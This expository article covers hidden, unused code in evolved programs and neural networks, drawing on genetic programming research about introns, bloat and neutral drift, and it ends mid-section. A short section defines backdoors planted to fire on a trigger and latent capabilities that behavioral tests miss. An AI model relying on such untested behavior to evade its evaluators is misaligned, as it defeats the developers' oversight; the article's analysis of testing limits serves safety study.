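# Hidden unused functionality in learned programs and the limits of behavioral testing

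## What it means for part of a learned program to be unused

A learned program is a computer program or neural network produced by automatic search or training rather than written by hand. Examples include computer code evolved by simulated natural selection and the language model behind a chatbot. The people who build such programs judge them largely by behavioral tests, which check only the outputs for chosen inputs. A learned program can pass all of these tests and still contain parts that played no role in passing them. Researchers in genetic programming, the field that evolves computer code, were already measuring such parts in the 1990s. The stakes are higher for neural networks, because a part that no test exercised could hold an ability or a fault that nobody knows about.

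### Two ways to get a program without writing it

In genetic programming, the user states a problem as a list of example inputs, usually with the right output for each. These examples are called fitness cases, and they do for an evolving program roughly what a test set does for a finished one. The user also chooses the building blocks, such as arithmetic operations, constants, and perhaps an if-statement. The computer then assembles a population of random programs, runs each one on the fitness cases, and gives it a fitness score based on how close its outputs are to the right ones. Nearly all of these first programs do badly, but some score better than others. Selection picks parents partly at random, favoring those with better scores. Crossover swaps pieces of code between two parents, and mutation randomly replaces a small piece, such as a constant or an operation. The computer scores the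 offspring and repeats the process until some program is good enough or time runs out.

The basic version of this loop selects programs by their outputs alone and never inspects their code, so a piece of code survives if the program containing it survives. Brameier (2004), in *On Linear Genetic Programming*, points out that information is lost in two places. Many different programs compute the same function, since code can contain pieces that don't affect what it computes. Different functions can also earn the same fitness, since the fitness cases are usually a small fraction of all possible inputs, so fitness reflects a program's behavior "only in part".

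A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters rather than in lines of code. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a neural network as a set of small connected computing units, or neurons, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and produces a single number. The parameters are these weights plus some similar constants called biases. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. To train a network, developers define a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right ones. Gradient descent works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats the process on more examples. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower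 set of examples.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose main parts are attention heads and feedforward layers. For each position in the text, an attention head scores the earlier positions for relevance and brings over a weighted sum of their information. A feedforward layer is a bank of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a shared stream of numbers running up through the network, which attention and feedforward layers read from and add their results to.

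Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that score well, whereas gradient descent calculates its changes. Both rely on a finite set of examples, as do the checks that follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between later-stage training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

### How a part can be unused

Code is dead if no input can make it run, as with code that runs only if 2 is less than 1. Real cases can be harder to spot. A condition may be nested inside another that rules it out, and Jackson (2009), in *The identification and exploitation of dormancy in genetic programming*, notes that recognizing such conflicts is a difficult analytical problem in general.

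Other code runs every time but makes no difference to the output. Brameier's programs are lists of instructions that write numbers into registers, which are named memory slots, and an instruction can be idle for two reasons. It may write its result into a register that no later calculation of the output reads, which Brameier calls a structural intron. In programs without loops or long jumps, a fast method finds all structural introns by working backwards from the output and marking every instruction on which the output depends. The unmarked instructions are idle. An instruction may also be a semantic intron, which writes to a register that matters but leaves the final answer unchanged, for instance by multiplying a value by 1, or by adding 1 just before another instruction subtracts it. Semantic introns are much harder to find, and no practical method finds them all.

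Ablation, the technique of removing or switching off a component to see what changes, gives a misleading result for the add-then-subtract pair. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf ablated evolved programs by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing. They counted the instruction as idle if the outputs on all the fitness cases stayed the same. Removing either half of the pair alone changes the output, so this method counts both halves as active even though together they accomplish nothing. Nordin and Banzhaf found few such pairs in their own runs, and those soon gave way to instructions that were individually idle, so the counts for their system were close to the true figure. Two components could also cancel each other in a transformer, where components add their outputs into one stream, and each would then look important when switched off alone.

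The remaining possibility is code that would run, and would matter, on inputs that have not yet occurred. From the outside, it looks exactly like dead code. Jackson recorded which pieces of each evolved program ran during scoring. When a piece never ran, it may be that no input can reach it or that the test cases were insufficient, and it is impossible to tell which from the record alone.

Being unused can also be a matter of degree. One of Jackson's examples divides a small quantity by *e* raised to the power *e*²⁰, a number so large that the computer almost always rounds the result to zero. The program still computes the small quantity, which would contribute to the output in exact arithmetic but in practice almost never does. Neural networks consist entirely of numerical contributions of varying size, so a workable definition for them has to refer to measurement. A dormant component is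 a part of the network with no measurable effect on outputs over a stated set of inputs. The same component may no longer qualify if the set of inputs changes or the measurement becomes more precise.

### Local and global introns

Genetic programmers borrowed the word intron from biology, where it means a stretch of DNA inside a gene that does not end up in the protein. In genetic programming, an intron is code that does not affect the program's output on the fitness cases. Because this definition does not cover other inputs, Nordin and Banzhaf distinguished two kinds of intron in 1995. A global intron has no effect for any valid input, while a local intron has no effect on the current fitness cases but may have one on other valid inputs.

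A global intron is code that is idle on every possible input, while a local intron is code that is idle on the fitness cases. Brameier warns that removing local introns may change how a program behaves on new data, whereas removing global introns cannot. The two kinds correspond to the two places where information is lost. Programs that differ only in global introns compute the same function, while programs that differ only in local introns can compute different functions and still get the same score.

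Whether an intron is local or global also depends on which inputs count as valid. A branch for negative numbers is a global intron in a program whose input is a person's age, but may be a local one in a program that reads a thermometer. If a program has a narrow specification, someone can define its valid inputs in advance. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so its developers can rule out very few inputs as invalid.

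### A worked example

Suppose the task is to compute the square of a whole number, the fitness cases are the inputs 0 to 10, and the search has produced this program:

```
if 2 < 1 then return x + 7
if x > 100 then return 0
return x * x
```

On the fitness cases, the program returns the correct squares, 0, 1, 4 and so on up to 100. The instruction "return x + 7" is a global intron because its condition is false for every x. The instruction "return 0" is a local intron because its condition is false for all eleven fitness cases but true when x is 101 or above. For those inputs, the program returns 0 instead of the square.

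Could a better scoring rule have caught this? Replace the 0 in the second line with an arbitrary formula *h*(*x*), and call the resulting program *P*. Then

*P*(*x*) = *x*² if *x* ≤ 100, and *P*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *x* > 100.

*P* does not use the formula *h* for inputs 0 to 10, so it produces the same eleven numbers whether *h*(*x*) is 0, *x*² or any other formula, including a harmful one. Any score that depends only on those eleven outputs is therefore the same in every case, and weighting the errors differently or repeating the tests will not change that. Testing all the inputs from 11 to 100 as well would tell the tester something new about the program but still nothing about *h*. Only an input above 100 can reveal anything about *h*, and a tester who does not know about the branch has no particular reason to try one.

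Nordin and Banzhaf gave a smaller example of the same problem. Their fitness cases were 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their program returned the square if the input was below 4 and otherwise 0. It scored perfectly, as did another program in their paper that did no multiplication and just listed the four right answers, with 0 for any other input. They considered penalizing length, which might remove the surplus branch. Because a length penalty depends on the code itself, it can work where a behavioral score cannot. In one of their runs, however, a constant penalty removed the introns completely but was strong enough to keep the search from reaching the best solution.

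A person reading the three-line program would find the branch in seconds. The same thing is easy to build into a neural network, where reading is far less help. Many networks use neurons of a type called ReLU, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network that squares numbers correctly and add one such neuron, so that the output becomes

*x*² + *w* · ReLU(*x* − 100),

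where *w* is the weight on the neuron's output. For every input from 0 to 10 the neuron gives zero, so the value of *w* makes no difference to any test. At *x* = 150 the neuron gives 50, and the answer is off by 50*w*. Here the neuron does a calculation on every input, unlike the branch in the evolved program, yet the tests are just as blind to it. The example is artificial, and it proves only that a network can contain the equivalent of a local intron. It does not establish that training tends to put one there.

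### Two routes by which an unused part comes to matter

Activation by modification happens when a change to the program itself makes unused code active. A mutation that turns "2 < 1" into "2 < 3" activates the first line of the example, so the program returns *x* + 7 for every input. Crossover can also activate code by moving it into another program, as Jackson describes for "sleeping" code. For a neural network, the modification is usually further training.

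In activation by input, the program does not change, but it receives an input that the tests did not contain. For example, a user enters 150 and gets 0 when the right answer is 22,500.

A local intron can start to affect a program's behavior through either a new input or a modification to the program, but a global intron can do so only through modification, since by definition no valid input activates it. Evidence about one route is therefore not evidence about the other. If an experiment finds that mutation often activates old introns in evolved programs, those introns might all have been global, in which case no valid input would have activated them in the unmodified programs. Similarly, if a program fails on an unfamiliar input, the failure reveals a gap in the tests but does not show whether mutation or retraining would activate anything else in the program.

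Unused behavior in a neural network can be brought out by an input or by modifying the network, and the two are easy to confuse. A backdoor is behavior that somebody plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A latent capability is something a model does not show in ordinary tests but can do with a better prompt, which is an input, or after a little further training, which is a modification. A skill that appears after further training may have been in the network all along, or the training may have created it. Inputs and modifications can both still bring out unused behavior once a model is in use, because users supply inputs that no tester thought of and developers often continue fine-tuning a model after its release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

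A three-line program is enough to prove that a learned program can contain unused parts. We need evidence to know whether search and training produce them in practice, and how many. For the neural networks now in use, the questions are whether they contain parts that did nothing during testing but would change the output on some input a user will eventually send, or after some update a developer will eventually make, and whether anyone could find those parts before then.

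## Measurements of how much unused code evolution accumulates, and why

Most of the code in a typical evolved program is unused. Early studies of genetic programming established this, according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), a paper on a variant that stores programs as fixed-size graphs. The exact share depends on the task, the programming language and, to a surprising degree, how researchers count unused code.

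### Ways of finding introns

The backward pass that Brameier uses to find structural introns never runs the program. It starts at the last instruction with a list of needed registers, which at first holds only the output register. If an instruction writes to a needed register, the method marks it as effective. It then takes that register off the list, because the instruction overwrites whatever was there before, and adds the registers that the instruction reads. It skips any instruction that writes to a register not on the list. Take this program, whose output is the final value of r0:

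```
1  r1 = r0 + 3
2  r2 = r1 * r1
3  r0 = r1 - r0
4  r1 = r2 + 1
5  r0 = r0 * 2
```

Line 5 writes r0, so it is effective, and r0 stays on the list because line 5 also reads it. Line 4 writes r1, which is not on the list. Line 3 writes r0, so it is effective, and it reads both r0 and r1, so r1 joins the list. Line 2 writes r2, which is not on the list. Line 1 writes r1, which is now on the list, so it is effective. Lines 2 and 4 are therefore structural introns. Line 4 uses the result of line 2, but its own result is never used. If an effective instruction follows an if-statement, the method also marks the condition as effective and keeps the register that the instruction writes on the list, because the condition may be false and the register would then keep its older value.

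The pass takes about as long as running the program on one fitness case. Brameier does it each time before scoring a program, then runs only the marked instructions. If 60% of a program is structural introns, scoring becomes about two and a half times as fast.

Brameier looks for semantic introns, which the backward pass misses, by deleting one instruction at a time and scoring the program again. A deletion stands only if the score is unchanged. Nordin and Banzhaf compared outputs, whereas a test on scores can also discard an instruction that changes some answers but not the total. Because earlier deletions stay in place, the method keeps one of two instructions that do the same job. Finding every idle combination would require testing every subset of the instructions, and a program of 60 instructions has more than 10¹⁸ subsets.

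Much of genetic programming uses trees instead of lists. Each operation is a node, and the branches below it compute its inputs. Jackson gives every program a second tree of the same shape, which holds a flag for each node. Every flag starts at "not visited" and changes when its node first runs. Jackson calls a node dormant if its flag is still "not visited" when scoring ends. This tracking takes little computation, but it misses code that runs and has no effect.

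Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, recorded the output of every branch on all the training data. They replaced a branch with a smaller one from anywhere in the program whenever the two gave the same outputs to five decimal places. This removes introns, but it also shortens code that contributes to the output, such as by turning *x* + *x* + *x* into 3 × *x*.

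In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) searched programs made of logic operations for branches that give the same output on every fitness case. Code beneath such a branch cannot affect the program's answer, so Langdon counts all of it as ineffective.

### How much of the program is idle

| Study | Task | What counted as idle | Idle share | Inputs for which this holds |
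|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brameier | Two curve-fitting and two classification tasks, mutation only | Structural introns | 50–59%, averaged over whole runs | All |
| Jackson | Steering an ant along a food trail, 20 runs | Nodes that never ran | 75–96% at the end | One trail |
| Jackson | Six-input multiplexer, one run | Nodes that never ran | 33% or about 75% at the end | All 64 |
| Banzhaf and Bakurov | Five prediction tasks on real data | Code that a smaller equivalent could replace | Half to two-thirds | Training data |
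| Langdon | Six-input multiplexer, one program from generation 400 | Nodes that cannot affect the answer | 99.3% | All 64 |

In the ant task, a program has 600 steps to guide a simulated ant to 89 pellets of food. During one typical run, the total number of nodes in Jackson's population rose from 19,000 in generation 10 to 196,000 in generation 50, while the number that ran stayed at about 12,600. About 20% of nodes were dormant in the random starting programs, and 93% were dormant by the end. Total size also climbed while active size stayed flat in a maze task, a space-invaders game and a parsing task.

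The two figures for Jackson's multiplexer come from the same evolved programs. A six-input multiplexer uses two of its yes-or-no inputs to select which of the other four to pass on. A third of the nodes were dormant when the computer evaluated both halves of every AND and OR, and about three-quarters were dormant when it skipped the second half wherever the first had already settled the answer. Skipping didn't change any program's answers, so part of the measured dormancy depends on how the code is run. The design of the language also affects how much unused code can appear. A program with a single register cannot contain structural introns, and no node is dormant in a task that uses only logic gates and always evaluates both halves.

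Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried a looser standard, under which a smaller branch could replace a larger one if their outputs were close. Programs then shrank by a factor of 10 to 20, but the accuracy of the best programs fell, so some of the removed code was contributing to the answers. The two-to-threefold reduction under the strict standard is a better estimate of how much code was unused, though it is still too high because it includes code that worked but was longer than necessary.

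Most of the methods show only that code was idle on the fitness cases. The backward pass is an exception because it uses no data, so the structural introns it finds are idle on every input. The multiplexer results also cover every input, since there are only 64 and both Jackson and Langdon tested them all. The ant, however, was tested on only one trail, and on another it might well run branches that were idle on this one.

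Feverati and Musso (2007), in *An evolutionary model with Turing machines*, evolved Turing machines, which are very simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. The task was to mark the positions of the prime numbers. Feverati and Musso classed a rule as non-coding if the machine never used it on one particular tape, which contained 300 zeros. One machine used 8 of its 16 rules. They note that for most unused rules, the classification depends on the choice of tape. The published percentages for the Turing machines, the ant and the prediction tasks combine local and global introns, so they don't measure how much unused code an unfamiliar input could activate.

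### How idle code can pay for itself

Unused code doesn't raise a program's score, so it's odd that selection doesn't keep it rare. In *Genetic Programming and Emergent Intelligence* (1994), Angeline proposed that this code, known as introns, emerges because it protects a program from crossover, since a random cut that lands in unused code does no harm. Nordin and Banzhaf expressed this as a formula in 1995.

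Suppose a program has fitness *f* and the population average is *f̄*. If selection were the only force, the program's share of the population would change by a factor of *f*/*f̄* in one generation. Crossover then spoils some of the copies, and for that to happen to a given copy three things have to go wrong. The copy must undergo crossover, which has probability *p*c. The crossover must hit effective code, and if all positions are equally likely, the probability of this is the effective length *C*e divided by the total length *C*a. Finally, the hit must do damage, with probability *p*d. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a copy is spoiled, and so the program's expected share *P* in the next generation is

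*P*(next) ≈ *P*(now) × (*f*/*f̄*) × (1 − *p*c × *C*e/*C*a × *p*d).

Nordin and Banzhaf call *f* multiplied by the last bracket the effective fitness, since it determines how many working copies a program leaves.

With a crossover rate of 0.9, a damage probability of 0.8 and 20 effective instructions, the bracketed factor for a program of 40 instructions in total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a program of 200, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.93. Even if the two programs compute the same thing and get the same score, the longer one leaves 45% more intact copies in each generation. If they start out equally common, it outnumbers the shorter one more than six to one after five generations. The returns from further padding diminish quickly, and extending the program to 2,000 instructions raises the factor only from 0.93 to 0.99.

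The formula also favors programs with less effective code. Suppose the 40-instruction program loses 10 of its effective instructions, leaving 10 effective out of 30. Its factor rises from 0.64 to 0.76. Even if the loss lowers its fitness by 15%, the program still leaves slightly more intact copies than before. Nordin and Banzhaf considered this undesirable because a worse program can displace a better one.

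In their experiment, they evolved 2,000 programs to fit a polynomial from ten fitness cases. From generation 2 to 7, scores improved rapidly and lengths changed little. Then the effective length shrank, and after that the total length grew exponentially while the effective length stayed small. Crossover did less and less damage after generation 15. These results agree with the formula, but growth in total length alone would have been weak evidence for it, because every other explanation of bloat predicts the same growth.

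### Langdon's long runs

Nordin and Banzhaf reported that total program length keeps growing exponentially without limit. Langdon ran evolution long enough to test this. In the main runs, 500 programs evolved to solve the six-input multiplexer, with crossover as the only source of change, until a program reached the limit of a million nodes. One run reached that limit after 5,355 generations. Every program in that run's population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the trees kept growing even though no higher score was possible.

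The programs' effective code hardly changed. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, 111 of them effective. A program from generation 500 had 16,831, including 141 effective ones arranged in much the same way. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, and all the effective code in the population fitted into a pattern of 721 positions near the root, the node that outputs the final answer.

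The code around this core is mostly beneath evolved constants, which are branches that give the same output on all 64 inputs. A branch that combines an input with its negation through AND always gives 0, and a deep enough combination of operations can also become constant. Everything below such a point is ineffective. Crossover may alter it thousands of times without consequence, although an unlucky change can stop the branch from being constant. In the 500 generations after the population first became uniformly perfect, 99.6% of children differed from their main parent only beneath a constant, and fewer than 1 in 200 of those children lost their perfect score. Among the few whose effective code changed, roughly 40% lost it.

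This leaves a small but steady pressure towards larger trees. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied a damaged child's root was smaller than average. Selection promptly removed the damaged children, so the average tree size rose slowly. In generations with no damaged children, selection had nothing to act on, and tree size drifted up or down.

Langdon concluded that bloat should have a rough ceiling in any finite population. The number of crossovers that hit the effective core in one generation is about the population size times the effective fraction of each tree. Once the trees are larger than the population size times the core size, fewer than one hit is expected per generation, and the pressure to grow fades. For the main runs, with a population of 500 and a core of 497 nodes, the ceiling is about 250,000 nodes.

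To test the idea, Langdon removed the size limit, cut the population to 50 and ran evolution ten times for up to 100,000 generations. If the core was of similar size, the ceiling should have been near 25,000 nodes. The largest trees in each run reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average tree was at most 6% of the largest size reached. The median of the average size over all the runs was 42,507 nodes. So 25,000 is a fair guide to where sizes tend to return, but not a hard limit. Only two of the ten populations ever solved the task, so the assumed core size is uncertain.

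### Tests of the rival explanations

Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, ran an unusually clean test of the protection explanation. Simulated agents foraged on a grid, each carrying a short program of instructions to look, move or reproduce. Agents reproduced without crossover, and each copy had a small chance of one mutation at a random place in its program. Under one setting, all the agents died within their first action cycle, during which only two instructions could run, so anything after the second instruction could never run.

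In Stevenson's experiment, a two-instruction program took over first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs replaced it, even though they ran the same two instructions. Every mutation in a two-instruction program hits working code, but only about one in ten does in a 20-instruction program. Stevenson then changed the rule so that each instruction had its own chance of mutating. Extra length no longer lowered the risk to the two working instructions, and longer programs lost their advantage. The experiment isolates the mechanism well and shows that protection from mutations can drive growth. But the programs had at most 27 instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the growth in larger systems is due to protection.

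*Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) gives evidence that introns are not needed for growth. Luke prevented inviable code from spreading through a population of program trees. Inviable code can be replaced with anything without changing the program's output. The trees grew more, whereas they should have grown less if inviable code were driving the growth. Luke argues that growth comes first and that inviable code is one of its results.

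This is strong evidence against the idea that inviable code causes bloat, but weaker evidence against protection in general as the cause. Most of the shielding in Langdon's trees came from code beneath constants, which crossover could in principle disrupt but rarely did. Langdon found that introns in the narrow sense were not enough to explain why children were so rarely damaged. Blocking only those introns might leave other code to provide the same protection.

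Code that significantly affects fitness can also grow, though slowly. When Banzhaf and Bakurov removed all the redundant code from programs, what remained still got longer over the generations, at a much lower rate than the full programs. Introns therefore explain only part of bloat.

Another explanation is hitchhiking, in which idle code spreads because it sits next to useful code and crossover copies the two together. Banzhaf and Bakurov credit Tackett with demonstrating this in program trees in 1994. Tackett also found that programs grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat when selection did not depend on fitness. That last finding doesn't favor hitchhiking over the other explanations here, since they all require some selection. Hitchhiking also depends on crossover, so it cannot explain why programs bloat under mutation alone, as Stevenson's did.

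Langdon and Poli attribute the accumulation of unused code to drift. Any given behavior has far more long versions than short ones, because there are many ways to add code that does nothing. If ten different idle instructions could go at the end of a program, there would be ten versions with one extra instruction, a hundred with two and a thousand with three. Once improvements become rare, the search drifts among programs of equal fitness, most of which are long.

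Brameier tested the role of such neutral changes by banning certain children from the population. On one curve-fitting task, where each mutation inserted or deleted a single instruction, programs averaged 140 instructions. Rejecting every child that scored worse than its parent barely changed the average, to 139, but rejecting every child that scored the same as its parent reduced it to 38. Three other tasks gave similar results. The ban on worse children excluded more children than the ban on equal ones, so the number excluded doesn't by itself explain the difference.

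This result is consistent with both drift and protection, because protection also works through neutral changes. An intron helps a program by making its children more likely to score the same as it does, so excluding those children removes the benefit. Brameier leaves both explanations open. With crossover, which can insert many instructions at once, programs grew even when Brameier excluded neutral children, so neutral drift is not always necessary for growth.

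In *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured a program's distance from an optimal one by the number of instructions that differ. They show that, at a given distance, adding instructions is more likely to produce a better child than removing them. This helps explain why programs grow while they are still improving, whereas drift matters most after improvement stalls. They also note that few earlier studies modeled bloat quantitatively, and that one of those assumed an infinitely large population.

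Removal bias, the last of the main explanations, arises from the tree structure of programs. Crossover removes one branch and attaches another at the same point. Removing a big branch tends to do more harm than removing a small one. The size of the new branch matters much less, because a branch of any size returns a single value. Surviving children therefore tend to have lost a small branch and gained one of any size.

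Soule and Heckendorn found evidence of this bias in trees in 2002 by comparing the change in fitness with the relative size of the piece removed or inserted. When Brameier repeated the experiment on lists of instructions, removal did more harm than insertion only for pieces longer than about 70% of the program. Changes that large are rare and usually ruin the program anyway. Langdon also found a bias in trees. Of 6,695 damaged children, 51% were smaller than their main parent and 30% were larger. But this effect was minor compared with the tendency for damaged children to come from small parents. Removal bias therefore looks real in trees but is unlikely to be a general cause of unused code.

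The best-supported view is that bloat has several causes whose relative importance depends on the system. Protection has the most direct experimental support, from Stevenson's change of mutation rule, and Langdon's counts of damaged children also support it.

### Whether introns help the search

Unused code, or introns, can protect a program from damage but also makes it harder to improve. Angeline saw introns as useful, and other researchers tried adding them on purpose. However, in *A Study in Program Response and the Negative Effects of Introns*, Andre and Teller (1996) found that adding introns, or making them easier to form, can seriously degrade the search.

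Jackson's results on the ant task were closer to neutral. In one typical run, 59% of crossovers landed on dormant code and could not change the score. When Jackson banned such crossovers, the chance of solving the task within 50 generations stayed at 13%, and the computing effort needed for a solution barely changed. Skipping the scoring of programs whose score could not have changed cut the running time by about two-thirds.

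In Brameier's mutation experiments, the effect of banning neutral children, which kept programs short, depended on the task. The ban more than halved the error on one curve-fitting task and slightly reduced it on the other, but raised it by roughly half on both classification tasks. Brameier suggests that the classification programs may have needed to be longer because they rely on if-statements to handle many special cases.

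## Experiments on whether evolved unused code later becomes active

Apart from any protection it offers, unused code could help a search because mutations can alter it without affecting the score, and an altered version may prove useful once a further mutation connects it to the rest of the program. Genetic programmers have been testing this idea since about 2000. There is good evidence that evolution brings unused code into use, fair evidence that this improves the search on some tasks, and very little evidence that the code was already a working routine when it came into use. People often conflate these three claims.

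### Cartesian genetic programming

Most of the experiments use Cartesian genetic programming, which stores a program as a fixed-length list of nodes. Each node specifies an operation and the sources of its inputs, which can be the program's own inputs or any earlier nodes. A final entry specifies which node supplies the output. Turner (2015) explains in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks using Cartesian Genetic Programming* that a node is active if it feeds into the output, directly or through other nodes. The computer finds the active nodes with a backward pass like Brameier's and skips the rest. The number of active nodes can rise and fall even though the list's length is fixed.

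An inactive node is a structural intron, so only activation by modification can bring it into use, never an unfamiliar input.

The search normally uses no crossover and keeps only one parent. The parent produces four children by mutation, with each entry in the list typically having about a 3% chance of changing to a random permitted value. The best child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. Because ties go to the child, changes that leave the score the same can spread, which is called neutral drift. According to *CGP++* (2024), a paper on a software implementation, this is still the common setup.

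The search replaces a parent only with a child that scores at least as well, so its best score can't fall. Inactive nodes therefore aren't useful here as protection for good programs against damage, though such protection helps explain bloat in other systems.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is *x*² + 2*x* and the fitness cases are 0, 1, 2 and 3, for which the right answers are 0, 3, 8 and 15. The current parent has three nodes:

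```
A = x + x
B = x - A
C = A + x
output: C
```

The program computes 3*x*, which gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, so its total error is 8. Nothing reads B, so B is inactive. Suppose one mutation changes B's second input from A to *x*, and another, in a different generation, changes its operation from subtraction to multiplication.

| Stage | What B computes | Error of the program | Error if C read B instead of *x* |
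|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *x* − A | 8 | 20 |
| After one neutral mutation | *x* − *x* | 8 | 14 |
| After two neutral mutations | *x* × *x* | 8 | 0 |

Each of these children ties with its parent and replaces it. A third mutation then switches C's second input from *x* to B, and the program computes the target exactly. The same switch at the start would have raised the error to 20, and selection would have rejected it.

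The three versions in the table give the same output for every *x*, so no behavioral test can distinguish them, but one is a single mutation away from the right answer. Nothing steered B towards *x* × *x*, and in most runs it would drift to something useless. Drift helps only by changing which programs are one mutation away, which gives a search that has run out of improvements new programs to try.

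### Searches with and without drift

The early experiments compared the usual rule, which lets a child replace its parent if they tie, with a stricter one that requires the child to be better. Vassilev and Miller did this in 2000 with a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Atkinson, Plump and Stepney (2019) report in *Evolving graphs with semantic neutral drift* that allowing ties significantly raised the success rate. Vassilev and Miller also found that neutral mutations became scarcer close to a perfect solution, according to a review by Galván-López, Poli and colleagues (2011), *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms... What do we know?*. In 2001, Yu and Miller evolved programs to decide whether three inputs contain an even number of ones, a task known as parity. They measured neutral change by counting the entries that differed between programs. The search succeeded more often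 when there was more neutral change, whatever the mutation rate.

However, rejecting ties is a crude way to study inactive nodes. It also blocks changes to active code that leave the output the same, and changes that replace one set of wrong answers with another that scores equally. And it still accepts any change to an inactive node if the same child also contains an improvement.

Turner separated these effects by freezing the inactive nodes so that mutations could not alter them, although a mutated active node could still connect to them. Turner ran ordinary search, search with frozen inactive nodes and search without ties on seven tasks, with 50 runs of each method per task. Each run used 100 nodes and 100,000 generations. The table gives the increase in final error over ordinary search.

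| Task | Inactive nodes frozen | Ties rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit parity | 51% | 162% |
| Four-bit adder | 13% | 98% |
| Four-bit multiplier | 4% | 33% |
| Balancing two poles | 79% | 61% |
| Curve fitting (Nguyen 10) | 105% | 127% |
| Curve fitting (Pagie 1) | 45% | 109% |
| Curve fitting (Tower) | 39% | 25% |

Freezing nodes made the result worse on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but Nguyen 10. On the parity task, ordinary search got an average of 45 of the 256 cases wrong. Search with frozen nodes got 68 wrong, and search without ties got 118 wrong, not much better than guessing. All 50 ordinary parity runs beat every run without ties.

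Turner also froze the inactive nodes in searches that already rejected ties. The error rose again on all seven tasks, significantly on five, though usually by a small amount. So altering inactive nodes helps somewhat even when the search keeps those changes only if the program also improves.

The freezing experiment is the best evidence that drift in unused code helps a search. Both versions of the search had inactive nodes and could connect them, so the experiment measures the value of altering the code before connecting it.

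It is less clear how far the result generalizes. A search with one parent and no crossover has few other sources of variety, and Turner acknowledges that drift may only be making up for the missing crossover. In Jackson's ant experiments, which did use crossover, preventing crossover from altering dormant code made almost no difference to the success rate. Turner also found no benefit from altering inactive nodes when using the same system to evolve neural networks.

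Vasicek also used Cartesian genetic programming to shrink logic circuits and found that banning neutral mutations made no difference to the results. Turner objects that the score in that experiment penalized size. Connecting an inactive node often makes a circuit bigger at first, so selection would have rejected many of the changes through which drift could help. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that drift is of little use when the user wants the smallest program.

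### Whether more inactive code is better

If altering inactive nodes helps, having more of them might help more. Miller and Smith (2006), in *Redundancy and computational efficiency in Cartesian genetic programming*, found that search worked best when the list of nodes was extremely long and over 95% of them were inactive. They raised the inactive share by making more nodes available, so it increased along with the length of the list.

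Turner repeated the experiment with lengths from 1 to 100,000 nodes, whereas Miller and Smith had stopped at 4,000. Each run lasted 10,000 generations. On all seven tasks, the error fell to a minimum as length increased, then rose. The best length was 50 nodes for pole balancing, 100 for the multiplier and 3,000 for the Tower problem. Beyond the best length, the share of inactive nodes kept rising while the results got worse, so a higher share can't be what improves the search.

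Many inactive nodes are also in places where they are unlikely ever to become active. A node can take input only from earlier nodes, so active nodes cluster near the start of the list, where more nodes can use their output. In *Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming's Evolutionary Mechanisms*, Goldman and Punch (2015) found that no ancestor of the final solution had ever used large parts of the list. On some problems, the solution needed less than 1% of it. They also tried reordering the nodes during the search, which allowed evolution to use the whole list.

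The same bias might explain why Cartesian genetic programming does not bloat, as Goldman argues in a blog post for the BEACON Center, an evolution research center. Miller had earlier attributed this to neutral drift, reasoning that most harmless mutations fall on inactive nodes and so do not enlarge the active part. Turner and Miller tested both explanations in *Cartesian Genetic Programming: Why No Bloat?* (2014) and rejected them.

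Extra drift doesn't seem to help either. Turner describes a method that keeps mutating a program until its active part changes and only then scores it, so many neutral mutations build up between scorings. On a three-bit parity task, this did no better than ordinary mutation that skipped scoring children whose active parts had not changed, probably because most inactive nodes have already mutated at least once by the time the search connects them.

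Atkinson and colleagues took the opposite approach and designed neutral changes to active code. They rewrote logic circuits using rules that can't change the output, such as replacing NOT (*a* AND *b*) with (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*), or *a* with NOT NOT *a*. In each generation, they applied one rewrite to the surviving program before it produced its four children. They tried this on 12 circuit tasks, with 100 nodes and 100 runs per task. Every run eventually succeeded, so they compared how many programs the search had to score.

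For a three-bit adder, the two kinds of rule above reduced the median from about 743,000 programs to 187,000, making search about four times as fast. They also reduced the median on every other task except a comparator circuit with 18 outputs. The searches also used far more of their nodes. On the adder, the average number of active nodes rose from 51 to 97 out of 100, so the faster search had almost no inactive code.

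The active programs were larger, and this alone might have explained the gain. To check, Atkinson and colleagues tried rules that only duplicated nodes or merged identical ones. On the adder, these rules gave a median of 593,000, not significantly better than ordinary search. The logical rules also worked about as well on the adders when only 50 nodes were available. The gain therefore seems to come from the rewriting itself. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a large stock of inactive code may be useful only when other kinds of neutral change are scarce.

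### Collins's critique of the parity results

Yu and Miller made the boldest claim for drift in their 2002 paper *Finding Needles in Haystacks is not Hard with Neutrality*. They used a 12-input parity task and in some runs allowed only one operation, EQ, which returns true when its two inputs are equal. Every program built from EQ either solves the task or gets exactly half of the cases right, so all wrong programs score the same and the score can't guide the search. Yu and Miller reported a success rate above 55% with at most 40,000 programs scored per run, whereas random sampling of programs in the same format found no solution.

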